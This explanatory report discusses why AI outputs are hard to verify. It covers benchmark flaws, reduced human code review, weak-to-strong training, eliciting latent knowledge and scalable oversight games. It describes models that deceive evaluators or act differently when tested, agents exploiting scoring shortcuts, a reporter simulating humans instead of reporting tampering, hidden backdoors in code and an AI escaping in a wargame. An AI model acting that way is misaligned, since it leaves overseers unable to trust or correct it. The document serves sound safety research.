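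Real use gives a better sample. Anthropic put the new Rust version into its programming assistant, Claude Code, in June 2026, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. A month later, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found it in his own copy of Claude Code and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. According to Sumner, the new version also fixes 128 bugs present in the old one. In one test, the old version's memory use grew to 6,745 megabytes after 2,000 repetitions of a task, compared with 609 for the new one.

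By these counts, the translation left users better off, even though nobody had read all of it. But the counts include only bugs that someone has found. Users soon report a crash, but a security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

### More code and less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a whole company that came to rely on AI for its code. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling developers' output with AI. The researchers measured the output of 802 developers in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

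The number of people reviewing the changes grew much more slowly, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company handled this mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests | Change |
|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% → 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% → 21% |
| An automated reviewer looked at it | 19% → 84% |
| The company merged it into the program | 91% → 85% |

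He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, because developers would have had to undo much more of the new code if it had broken the company's products every week.

Flat merge and revert rates can't rule out a slower decline in quality. The merge rate measures how often changes pass review, so it is a poor measure of quality if review has become less strict. A revert happens only after someone notices a problem. If 4% of changes are faulty and people notice half of the faults in time to undo them, the company reverts 2% of its changes. If 8% are faulty and people notice only a quarter, it still reverts 2%. With fewer people reading the code, they may well have been noticing a smaller share of the faults.

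He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures leave out defects, incidents and how hard the code will be to maintain. This month's figures won't show whether a badly organised program will make every change slower two years from now.

Studies of other projects give a mixed picture of how much people review AI-assisted code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Among all the AI-assisted pull requests, those from people with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, which is the opposite of the pattern for pull requests written without AI. In the 224 organisations covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a second person reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by 8.1 percentage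 points at the median. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

### Benchmarks that reject correct work

The tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects. A model reads a description of a problem, changes the code, and passes if the new code satisfies a set of tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, and AI companies widely used it to measure progress.

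In February 2026 OpenAI advised against further use of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of some of its problems. According to Useful Machines, the audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests or descriptions. Theory Delta reports that 35.5% had tests that were too strict, for example because they required a function name that the description never mentioned. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out.

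The auditors picked problems that models often failed, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the 82 faulty problems are 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved every problem as described, and failed all 82 because of the faults, would score about 84%.

A model could still pass some of these tests if it has memorised the answer. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original human fixes, probably because the projects' code was in the models' training data. A model that has memorised a fix can supply the function name that the description omits, so it can pass a test that a programmer working only from the description could fail.

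OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that one too. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But about 30% of the tasks had serious faults, according to NeuronFeed. If so, a model that passes 80.3% of all the tasks must be passing some faulty ones, and passing a faulty task is weak evidence that the work is right.

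Mathematics benchmarks have had similar trouble. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult problems, to deal with errors in 42% of them.

Such errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong. A model that solves 60% of the problems gets 40% wrong and is marked wrong on another 3% because its correct answers don't match the official ones, so benchmark errors cause about 7% of its recorded failures. A model that solves 98% gets 2% wrong and is marked wrong on another 4.9%, so benchmark errors cause about 71%. A developer who kept training that model on its recorded failures would mostly be teaching it to reproduce the benchmark's errors.

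Auditors can find errors more quickly by starting with the problems that good models fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. This mainly finds tests that are too strict. Models will rarely fail a test that is so lenient it passes wrong programs, so auditors using this method will have no reason to look at it.

### Scoring forecasts

Once its date has passed, a precise forecast is easy to check. If it is a probability, one outcome settles very little, but a checker can learn more from many forecasts. One common measure is the *Brier score*,

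(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the event's real chance is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term. The first is zero only when p equals q, so she gets the best expected score by reporting what she thinks the chance is. But if she says 70% when the real chance is 60%, she loses only 0.01 per question on average, while luck can change her score on a single question by 0.4.

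A checker therefore needs many questions to detect a forecaster who is slightly overconfident. Suppose a company looks only at events to which a model gives a 70% chance. It will accept the model if these events happen about 70% of the time and reject it if they happen only 60% of the time. It wants at most a 5% chance of a false acceptance and an 80% chance of accepting a model that deserves it. By the usual approximation, the number of resolved questions it needs is

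n = [(1.645 √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 142

The square roots measure how much luck affects each question, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Ten questions would be far too few, because the chance that at least seven of a model's ten events happen would be 65% for the better model and 38% for the worse one.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Forecasts about car sales, oil demand and air pollution are not, because one war or one cheap battery could affect them all. For n questions with a correlation of c between every pair, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative is

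n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

With a correlation of only 0.1, the 142 questions give about as much information as nine independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind can't raise that equivalent number above ten.

Forecasts can be well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often things happen, without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days in a city, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A checker should therefore compare a model's scores with those of a simple rule, such as always giving the long-run average.

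These methods work well for forecasts about next month, but they help much less with a forecast that most new cars sold in India in 2040 will be electric. Even if a company could come up with 142 independent forecasts about 2040 for the model to make, it would have to wait 14 years to score them, and by then it would have replaced the model many times.

The model could help by also forecasting milestones. If it forecasts that electric cars will reach 15% of sales by 2030 and they reach only 5%, the company has an early reason to doubt the rest of the forecast. Reaching 15% would be weaker evidence that the rest is right, since their share could still level off at 30%. Researchers could also train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it about 2020, and check its answers immediately. But that model would have much less text to learn from, so its score may not apply to a current model.

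### Advice and the path not taken

An outcome doesn't show whether advice was good unless someone can tell what would have happened without it. Suppose a retailer closes 20 shops on a model's advice, and its profits rise by £5 million. If they would have risen by £8 million with the shops open, the advice cost the retailer £3 million, but its accounts show only the £5 million rise.

For smaller decisions, the retailer can create a comparison. If a model recommends longer opening hours, the retailer can choose 100 of its 200 shops at random, extend their hours and compare their profits with those of the other 100. Chance differences between the shops will mostly cancel out.

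The comparison is much less certain without random assignment. In the study by He and colleagues, developers chose when to start using AI, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same in those months. For example, if a developer who starts using AI goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is 6 pull requests. Even with 28 months of detailed records on hundreds of people, the estimated average increase on adopting AI ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and one of the estimates could have been due to chance.

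A government deciding whether to join a currency union has far less evidence. It can observe what happens if it joins or if it stays out, but not both. Economists can compare it with similar countries, but there are few such countries and they differ in many other ways. Another model could estimate what would have happened under the other choice, but nobody can check that estimate against an outcome either.

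Checking by results also works only if the results include everything that matters. From the 1920s, fuel companies added lead to petrol because it made engines run more smoothly, and any driver could confirm that it worked. But the exhaust harmed children's brains, which tests on engines could not have shown.

### Plans that people can try only once

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, an essay published by the research institute MIRI, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people will be unable to check the AI outputs that matter most. The essay concerns AI systems powerful enough to kill everyone if they had the wrong goals. Yudkowsky expects that soon after one group can build such a system, several others will be able to. He concludes that somebody would have to use an early system to prevent the others from being built, which he calls a *pivotal act*. His example, which he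 doesn't recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI models run on.

Yudkowsky argues that no AI output could save the world and also be safely checked by people before they use it. If people already knew how to save the world, they wouldn't need the AI, so its plan must depend on something that it has worked out and people don't know. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to predict everything the plan will do. They can't safely try it either, because they might not survive a failure.

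Yudkowsky compares an AI's plan to the design of an air conditioner shown to someone from the thirteenth century. She would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics that nobody knew then. The comparison supports his claim that people may be unable to judge a plan by reading it. But she could build the machine and feel the cold air. To rule out that kind of check, Yudkowsky also needs his claim that a pivotal act cannot be tested safely.

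The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of the essay but finds this part overstated. In *On AGI Ruin*, he points out that people can often understand and judge a plan they had no hope of thinking of themselves. He doubts that this applies to nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky uses as an example of a dangerous task. Mowshowitz thinks the claim that matters is that no combination of outputs people can check would be enough for a pivotal act. He thinks this may well be true, since many people have looked for such a combination and failed, but he isn't convinced, because they may all have had the same blind spots.

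In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) rejects the idea that everything depends on a single act. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger gradually, for example by advancing research on how to give AI the right goals or by demonstrating the risks convincingly. He also expects early systems to carry out big projects by combining skills learned on smaller tasks, where feedback comes sooner. He agrees that people have to succeed on the first critical attempt, but thinks they can learn a lot from earlier, non-critical attempts. He acknowledges that he mostly states these points without arguing for them.

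### Testing the parts of a plan

Christiano's answer depends partly on people being able to divide a plan into parts and try each one safely. Companies develop vaccines this way, testing them on cells, then animals, then a few dozen volunteers, then thousands. Vaccinating a whole country mostly repeats the last trial on more people. A side effect that strikes one person in a million may appear only at that stage, but doctors can then stop using the vaccine.

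A plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere is harder to test. Engineers could test the aircraft, sprayers and particles separately, but a small trial would not show what the full programme would do to the monsoon, because ordinary changes in the weather would hide the trial's effect. The time it takes to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size. If the full programme's effect on rainfall took 10 years to detect, a trial with a tenth of that effect would need about 1,000 years.

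Parts that work separately can also fail when combined. A plan with 20 parts has 190 pairs that might interfere with each other, and 1,140 groups of three. Engineers usually deal with this by testing the complete system, but they can't do that if its first use is irreversible.

Yudkowsky raises a related problem with testing the AI itself. People have to test it where it can't do serious harm, but they need to know how it will behave when it can. He thinks the change between these conditions is drastic, and that many problems will appear only afterwards. Christiano expects developers to keep training and testing systems as their abilities gradually increase, so that each step is small. He also thinks researchers can study some of the worst problems in advance, such as an AI that behaves well only to deceive its developers.

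Small steps reduce how much people have to take on trust, but not to zero. Suppose researchers use an AI to develop a new way of detecting deception. They can try it on weak models deliberately trained to deceive, where a failure does little harm. But when they first rely on it to decide whether a much more powerful model is safe, they are using it in conditions no trial has covered. Their earlier results are good evidence if this model is only slightly more capable than the last one they tested, but may be nearly worthless if it is far more capable.

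Testing each step also takes time, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on there being very little, perhaps two years before competitors catch up with the first group. A series of trials that would work over twenty years might be no use in two. Neither he nor Christiano can show from past outcomes how much time there will be, because nobody has been in this situation before.

Christiano points out that trial and error may miss some harmful actions because people may not be able to recognise their consequences for many years. By then, the world may be too complicated for people to judge whether those consequences are good or bad. For example, a company that automates one department after another could get good results at every step for ten years, then discover that the first step was a mistake. It might no longer be able to undo that step, because everything it had done since would depend on it.

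## Relying on a model's record when its text cannot be checked

When people can neither check an answer nor wait for its consequences, they can still ask how often its author has been right before. A driver can reasonably trust a mechanic who has been right about nine engines out of ten. A model can build a much longer record, because it may answer thousands of questions a day and people can look up some of the answers.

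But the record covers only cases that somebody could check. Anyone who applies it to other cases assumes that they resemble the checkable ones in whatever affects the model's accuracy, and that the model treats both the same way. This is plausible for the mechanic. If a customer sells the car instead of repairing it, nobody learns whether the diagnosis was right, but the sale has little to do with how hard the fault was to find. But suppose a law firm uses a model that summarises statutes accurately, and asks it how a court would decide a question no court has considered. The lack of precedents makes the answer impossible to check, and also makes the model more likely to be wrong.

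### What 300 spot checks establish

Suppose an insurer has a model decide 10,000 claims. Experts review 300 of them, chosen at random, and find no mistakes. If the model were wrong about 1% of the claims, the chance of this would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, n random checks without a failure put the rate below roughly 3/n with the same confidence.

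This holds only for the pool from which the experts drew the claims. If 1,000 of the claims have too few records for anyone to review, all 300 checks must have come from the other 9,000. The checks put no limit on the model's errors in the remaining 1,000, so the error rate for all the claims could be as high as

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

Reviewing more of the 9,000 would lower the first term but could never bring the total below 10%.

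The calculation also assumes that the experts recognise every mistake. If they catch only half, 300 reviews without a detected mistake show that the error rate is below about 2%. If they never recognise one kind of mistake, no number of reviews can put an upper bound on how often the model makes it.

The insurer can do better if reviewing the 1,000 claims is expensive but possible. It could pay investigators to reconstruct the missing records for a random 50. If they found no mistakes, the error rate across all 1,000 would probably be below about 6%. The insurer could also sort the reviewable claims by difficulty. If the model is wrong about 1% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, the insurer should expect the model to do worse on the claims that nobody can review, but won't know how much worse.

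The model can't predict which claims a random check will cover, but it may be able to tell which ones the experts can't review, since it has the same incomplete records. This matters even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. If training rewarded accuracy only on reviewable claims, the model may have learned to make the rest merely plausible.

A model's record on special tests is weaker evidence than its record in ordinary work, because the model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated. A model's written reasoning may not reveal whether it behaves differently in tests. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that such reasoning has become weaker evidence of how models reach their answers.

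### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers can also try to train a model to do well on cases its supervisors can't judge. If a beginner marks 1,000 Hungarian sentences as right or wrong and makes many mistakes, a fluent speaker who sees the marks may realise that they are about grammar and then mark new sentences better than the beginner could. She might instead conclude that she is supposed to copy the beginner, mistakes included.

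Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested which of these happens with language models. They worked at OpenAI and used models from the GPT-4 family, with a small model in place of the human supervisor. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers and measured its accuracy on new questions.
2. The small model labelled more examples, and the researchers trained a large model on those labels.
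3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

share recovered = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the questions right, and the large model gets 90% right after training on correct answers but 75% after training on the small model's labels. The share recovered is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. A share of 0 means the large model did no better than the small model, and a share of 1 means it did as well as it did after training on correct answers.

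The large models nearly always did better than their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, which was four years older. On chess puzzles, the share was close to zero with the weakest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in ability. The share was only about 10% when the large model learned to be a reward model, the closest of the three tasks to overseeing other models.

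Burns and colleagues also found that when the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell as further training led it to pick up the teacher's mistakes. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have increased the share recovered by 15 percentage points, but identifying that moment requires the correct answers. They had more success with a method that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the typical share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, though on some other tasks it made little difference or made results worse.

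Calculating each of the three numbers in the formula requires knowing the correct answers. A developer could train a model on people's opinions about untested points of law, but could not tell whether it had recovered half the gap or none. The experiment therefore supports relying on such a model only if people's mistakes resemble those of a small model.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons to expect that real cases will be harder. Large models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may imitate a person's mistakes more easily than a small model's. Their training data may also have included answers to similar questions, but nobody will have written down answers to questions beyond human ability.

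### Later results with weak teachers

Work since 2023 has made the method more effective, but it still needs known answers. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the method's limits mainly to the quality of the teacher and to what the training rewards. It also supports the earlier finding that students should not train on a weak teacher's labels for too long.

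*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested students on text that differed from their training examples, which is closer to the step from checkable to uncheckable cases. The basic method recovered 11% of the gap for one pair of models and 30% for another. One method that combined three teachers left the students less accurate than the teacher. The paper's own method, which also used three teachers, recovered 75% and 86%. But the gap was only about four percentage points for each pair, so even the best method raised accuracy by less than four points.

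*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), a study by Anthropic and its research fellows, compared human researchers with AI agents, using small open models as both teacher and student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of preferences between chatbot answers and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for a combined 800 hours and recovered 97%.

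The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, and each time they received a score based on correct answers they couldn't see. They were therefore searching for methods that scored well on this particular test. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another worked on mathematics and failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been due to chance.

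The agents also found shortcuts. On the mathematics problems, for example, the most common answer was often correct, so the agents could score well by choosing it, without learning anything from the teacher. The researchers discovered this because they could examine problems with known answers. The shortcut would fail on a question that nearly everyone gets wrong.

### The diamond in the vault

A strong model may already contain information its supervisor lacks. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call the problem of getting a model to report such information *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which is also the title of their paper. They explain it with an imaginary vault.

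An AI system guards a diamond by operating a vault's many doors, sensors and other devices. A part of the system called the predictor works out what the vault's camera would show under each possible plan, and the system carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video.

One plan might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show an old recording, so that the video looks perfect. To predict what the camera will show, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. In this sense, it has information that the diamond is gone, which the people watching lack.

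The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor has worked out. The *human simulator* answers with what it predicts a person would believe after watching the video.

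| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in plain view | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows an old recording | "No" | "Yes" |

The first two rows can appear in the training data, but the third can't, because the people who write the answers would get it wrong. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so training gives them the same score and doesn't favour the honest one. Spot checks don't help, since both would pass 300 out of 300. If people make a few mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator even scores higher, because it repeats their mistakes and the direct translator doesn't.

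The same thing can happen with text. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on an engineer's verdicts to judge whether code is correct. Even if every verdict is right, the model may learn to predict the engineer's verdict rather than whether the code is correct. It would then say that code is correct when it has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

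Friedl and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not distinguish between models that do equally well in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and a model can learn their pattern, then every model that earns the highest possible reward simulates the evaluator.

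The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that honest models are unlikely. Real training methods produce some models more often than others with equal scores, and may tend towards whichever solution is easier to learn. Direct translation might be easier, since the predictor has already done most of the necessary computation. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to encourage direct translation, but argued that each could still fail.

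An honest report can also be false. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it gives what the model calculates to be most probable. On a cloudy day, a model with only temperature, rainfall and wind readings might honestly answer that the sun was shining. The theorem also assumes that the person and the model divide the world into the same variables. If nothing in the model's calculations corresponds to a contract being "fair", it isn't clear what an honest answer about fairness would be.

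### Looking for the answer inside the model

Researchers have tried to find what a model has worked out using methods that don't rely on people to judge the hard cases. One method has the model label a set of statements as true or false so that the labels are logically consistent and each is easy to predict from the others. Another uses a *probe*, a simple formula that classifies a statement using the numbers the model computes as it processes that statement. Researchers can train a probe on easy questions, or look for a pattern that gives opposite values to a statement and its denial.

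These methods depend on the model already using the distinction that people care about. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with pairs of poems in which the "better" one always mentions the sun. Without any examples of this preference, the labelling method did no better than guessing. Truth is a more natural distinction than a liking for the sun, but sorting statements by whether a conservative would agree with them can produce labels that are just as consistent.

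Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that such confusions happen in practice. In one test, the statements differed in both accuracy and political leaning, and most methods tended to sort them by political leaning even when the prompt specified accuracy. In another, the model chose between two solutions to a mathematics problem after reading that a character agreed with one of them, and the character's opinion affected the results. The researchers also tried probes trained on easy comparisons between numbers, and combinations of methods. None worked reliably across their tests, which used two open models from 2024.

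The researchers could detect these failures because they had the correct labels. Someone using the same method on statements nobody can check would get complete and consistent answers, with no sign that the answers reflected political leaning instead of truth.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) proposes training a model on judgments of varying quality, so that it learns which standard applies to each, and then asking it to meet the standard of an ideal evaluator. For example, the training might include verdicts on contracts from a student with five minutes and from a specialist with a day. The model could learn how verdicts change as the evaluator improves, and continue the trend. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the method still relies on extrapolating from cases that people could judge. If specialists share a mistake, the model may treat it as part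 of the ideal standard.

### What a supervisor can learn from text alone

In March 2026, Mason and Anand went further in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, claiming to prove that a supervisor who sees only a model's text can't verify its honesty. They call a model honest if it gives the correct answer when a question has one and declines to answer when there is none. This definition is stricter than requiring a model to report what it considers most probable, because it counts a sincere mistake as dishonest.

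The paper's example is a question about what a Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if it doesn't. Suppose the model's answer depends only on the question, and honesty requires it to respond correctly with probability at least 1 − ε in each case. It would then have to give the conclusion and decline to answer, each with probability at least 1 − ε. This is impossible if ε is less than one half, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1.

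The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the same model exists in both worlds. If the study existed, the model's training data would be different and might include it. The theorem is also about what the model can distinguish, regardless of what the supervisor sees.

In a second theorem, about the supervisor, the model can look things up, so its answers can differ between the two worlds. But the supervisor can do only a limited amount of checking per answer, and checking a plausible summary of the study would take more than that in either world. He therefore sees the same text and gives the same reward whether the summary is accurate or invented. The model can't learn from his feedback on that answer when to give it and when to decline.

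The assumption that the check takes too long already contains most of the conclusion. With more time, the supervisor could search for the study. The proof also covers only feedback on the one answer he can't check. He can check other citations, and the model might learn from those to decline whenever it finds no source. Burns and colleagues measured this kind of generalisation, but the theorem doesn't settle whether it would happen here. Mason and Anand checked their proofs in Lean, but they acknowledge that the Lean proof shows only that the feedback has the same effect in both worlds. The step from there to "no learning algorithm can succeed" is an informal argument.

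What remains is the difficulty with the report on bird counts, which may read the same whether or not anyone counted the birds.

The paper's experiments address a more practical question: whether information from inside the model helps a supervisor decide which answers to check. When a model writes, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The entropy of those probabilities,

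H = −Σ p log₂ p

measures how undecided the model is. If two tokens have a 50% chance each, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is about 0.08 bits. The finished text contains only the chosen token, so a reader can't see the difference.

Mason and Anand asked four small open models 200 questions. Half were questions the models could not know the answer to, such as ones about invented people or future events. Entropy distinguished between the two kinds of question with a score of 0.757, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, which means the models tended to express more confidence in answers they had made up.

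Without any checks, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. The table shows how this changes if a supervisor can check some of the responses and correct every mistake he finds. The figures for random choice are expected averages.

| Share of responses checked | Chosen at random | Longest first | Chosen by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% |

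Entropy therefore makes limited checking more effective, but it improves on checking the longest responses by only 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. The score of 0.757 measures how well entropy separates answerable from unanswerable questions, not honest from dishonest answers. The paper is also inconsistent about the signal's direction. Invented answers have higher entropy than facts in one caption and lower entropy in another.

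Invented citations had lower entropy than real ones. A model can easily produce a plausible author and year, but has to choose among less familiar details to give a real reference. Mason and Anand checked citations by looking up whether the source existed. They point out that entropy measures a model's confidence, not whether its answer is true, and that training might weaken the connection between the two.

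Developers can examine much more than entropy, including the internal numbers that probes use, while outsiders often receive only the text. But someone still has to establish what these signals mean. Mason and Anand advise users to adjust the entropy threshold for each new field by testing it on questions with known answers. This is impossible in a field where nobody knows the answers.

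## Using models to oversee more capable models

An overseer may try proofs, debate, tests and the model's track record and still have answers she can't assess. Concluding from this that she can't oversee a model more capable than herself requires further premises, some of which are more secure than others.

### From uncheckable text to a limit on oversight

The argument runs as follows:

1. A model can produce useful text that its overseer can't verify with the time, knowledge and tools she has.
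2. As models become more capable, more of their useful output is like this.
3. If a right answer and a wrong one look the same to the overseer, she has to accept both or reject both.
4. If she accepts both, selection and training will favour answers that look right, whether or not they are.
5. Some of the wrong answers she accepts will do serious harm before anyone notices.

It follows that her approval is not enough to make the model's output safe to use.

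There is strong evidence that useful text can be impossible for a particular overseer to check. In OpenAI's 2022 study of summaries, reviewers missed more than half of the hidden flaws even with help from a critic model. There is much less evidence for useful text that nobody could ever check. The clearest cases involve questions with no agreed standard and decisions that people can make only once.

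The uncheckable share of useful text is less certain to grow. A more capable model can attempt harder problems, but it can also write proofs, tests and clearer explanations that help people check its work. In 2026 models made many mathematical results easier to check by formalising them. The share seems most likely to grow in fields such as law and long-range planning, where nobody knows what a proof would look like.

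An overseer who can't tell two answers apart can sometimes have a random sample of answers checked more closely. This helps if an expert could find the mistake given a week. If nobody could find it, the overseer has to treat the two answers alike. Experiments also show that selecting answers by a checker's judgments can favor convincing mistakes, though the effect varies a lot with the checker and the task.

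The harm depends on what people do with the answers. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening, but wrongly judging a model safe to run a power station could kill people. The argument is therefore strongest for decisions that people can't reverse, and very weak where mistakes do little harm and soon become obvious.

### Four responses and what they cost

Suppose the company that runs an electricity grid asks a model for ways to reduce power cuts. The model makes 1,000 proposals, and 80% of them would help. Engineers can test 400 of them in a simulator, but the other 600 depend on things the simulator doesn't cover, such as how customers will react.

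The company could accept only the proposals it can check. If 80% of the testable proposals are good and the simulator is reliable, it gets 320 improvements and hardly any mistakes, but it gives up the 480 good proposals among the other 600. If a rival accepts everything and is lucky for a few years, the cautious company may come under pressure to accept everything too.

It can also demand a certificate, or an argument that its engineers can follow. For 100 of the 600 proposals, the model might be able to prove that the change will never overload a power line. The engineers still have to state exactly what the model should prove, and a proof about overloads won't cover a storm that brings the lines down. This requirement also rules out good proposals that nobody can justify in this way.

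A checker as capable as the generator could review all 600. If it passes 90% of the good proposals and catches 70% of the bad ones, the company gets 432 more improvements and 36 harmful changes, so 7.7% of the proposals it accepts from this group are harmful. But the company can't measure those two rates on proposals it has no other way to check. It has also added a second model whose work its engineers can't fully judge, and the two models may make the same mistakes.

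Finally, the company can rely on the generator's track record. This takes almost no effort and rejects no good proposals. If 95% of the model's tested proposals had been good, the company might accept the untested ones too. It would then be assuming that the model does as well on proposals nobody can test. If that assumption is wrong, the company won't know how many harmful changes it has made.

The company could rely on the model's track record for changes that an engineer can undo in a minute, and demand proof for any change that could black out a region.

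### Chains of overseers

A company that checks a model with an equally capable one needs a reason to trust the checker. One proposal is to build that trust in small steps. People check a model they can still assess, that model checks a slightly more capable one, and so on.

If a chain has five links and each holds with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all five hold is

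0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

For a given reliability per link, shared errors make the whole chain more likely to hold. The probability that every link holds is 0.95 if a single cause makes them all hold or fail together, and 0.75 if no two links ever fail together.

But they also make a failure harder to notice. Like judge models with the same blind spot, the overseers may all miss the same flaw, so having more of them examine the final model adds little protection.

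An early failure can also weaken the later links. A model that has learned to overlook a certain flaw may approve a successor with the same flaw, and an estimate of 0.95 is then far too high for every link that follows. Developers can test the first link on problems with known answers, but they can't easily measure the later ones in advance, because the fifth may involve work that nobody can check.

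### Four games between a guard and an intruder

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and an intruder, which they call Houdini. Each model played both roles and received a separate rating for each, similar to a chess rating. If the guard's rating is G and the intruder's is H, the guard's chance of winning is

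1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The guard has a 50% chance if the two ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance if the intruder is rated 400 points higher.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to rise steadily with general ability, except among models too weak to play at all and models that already play perfectly. A simple counting game roughly confirmed this. They then studied four games that are closer to oversight:

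- In Mafia, a group of villagers talk and vote to find out which player is secretly eliminating them. The villagers are the guards.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and the guard is the judge.
- In Backdoor Code, the intruder hides a flaw in a program that still passes its original tests. The guard reads the code and tries to spot the flaw.
- In Wargames, an AI at an imaginary company tries to escape while another AI tries to stop it. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the escape succeeded.

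The table shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the final intruder is 400 points more capable than the first guard. The estimates assume a chain with the best number of links.

| Game | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Intruder | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

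The chance that oversight succeeds generally falls further as the capability gap widens. The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Backdoor Code, more capable intruders did better mainly because their hidden flaws were more likely to work. Guards were no more likely to miss a working flaw if a more capable model had written it.

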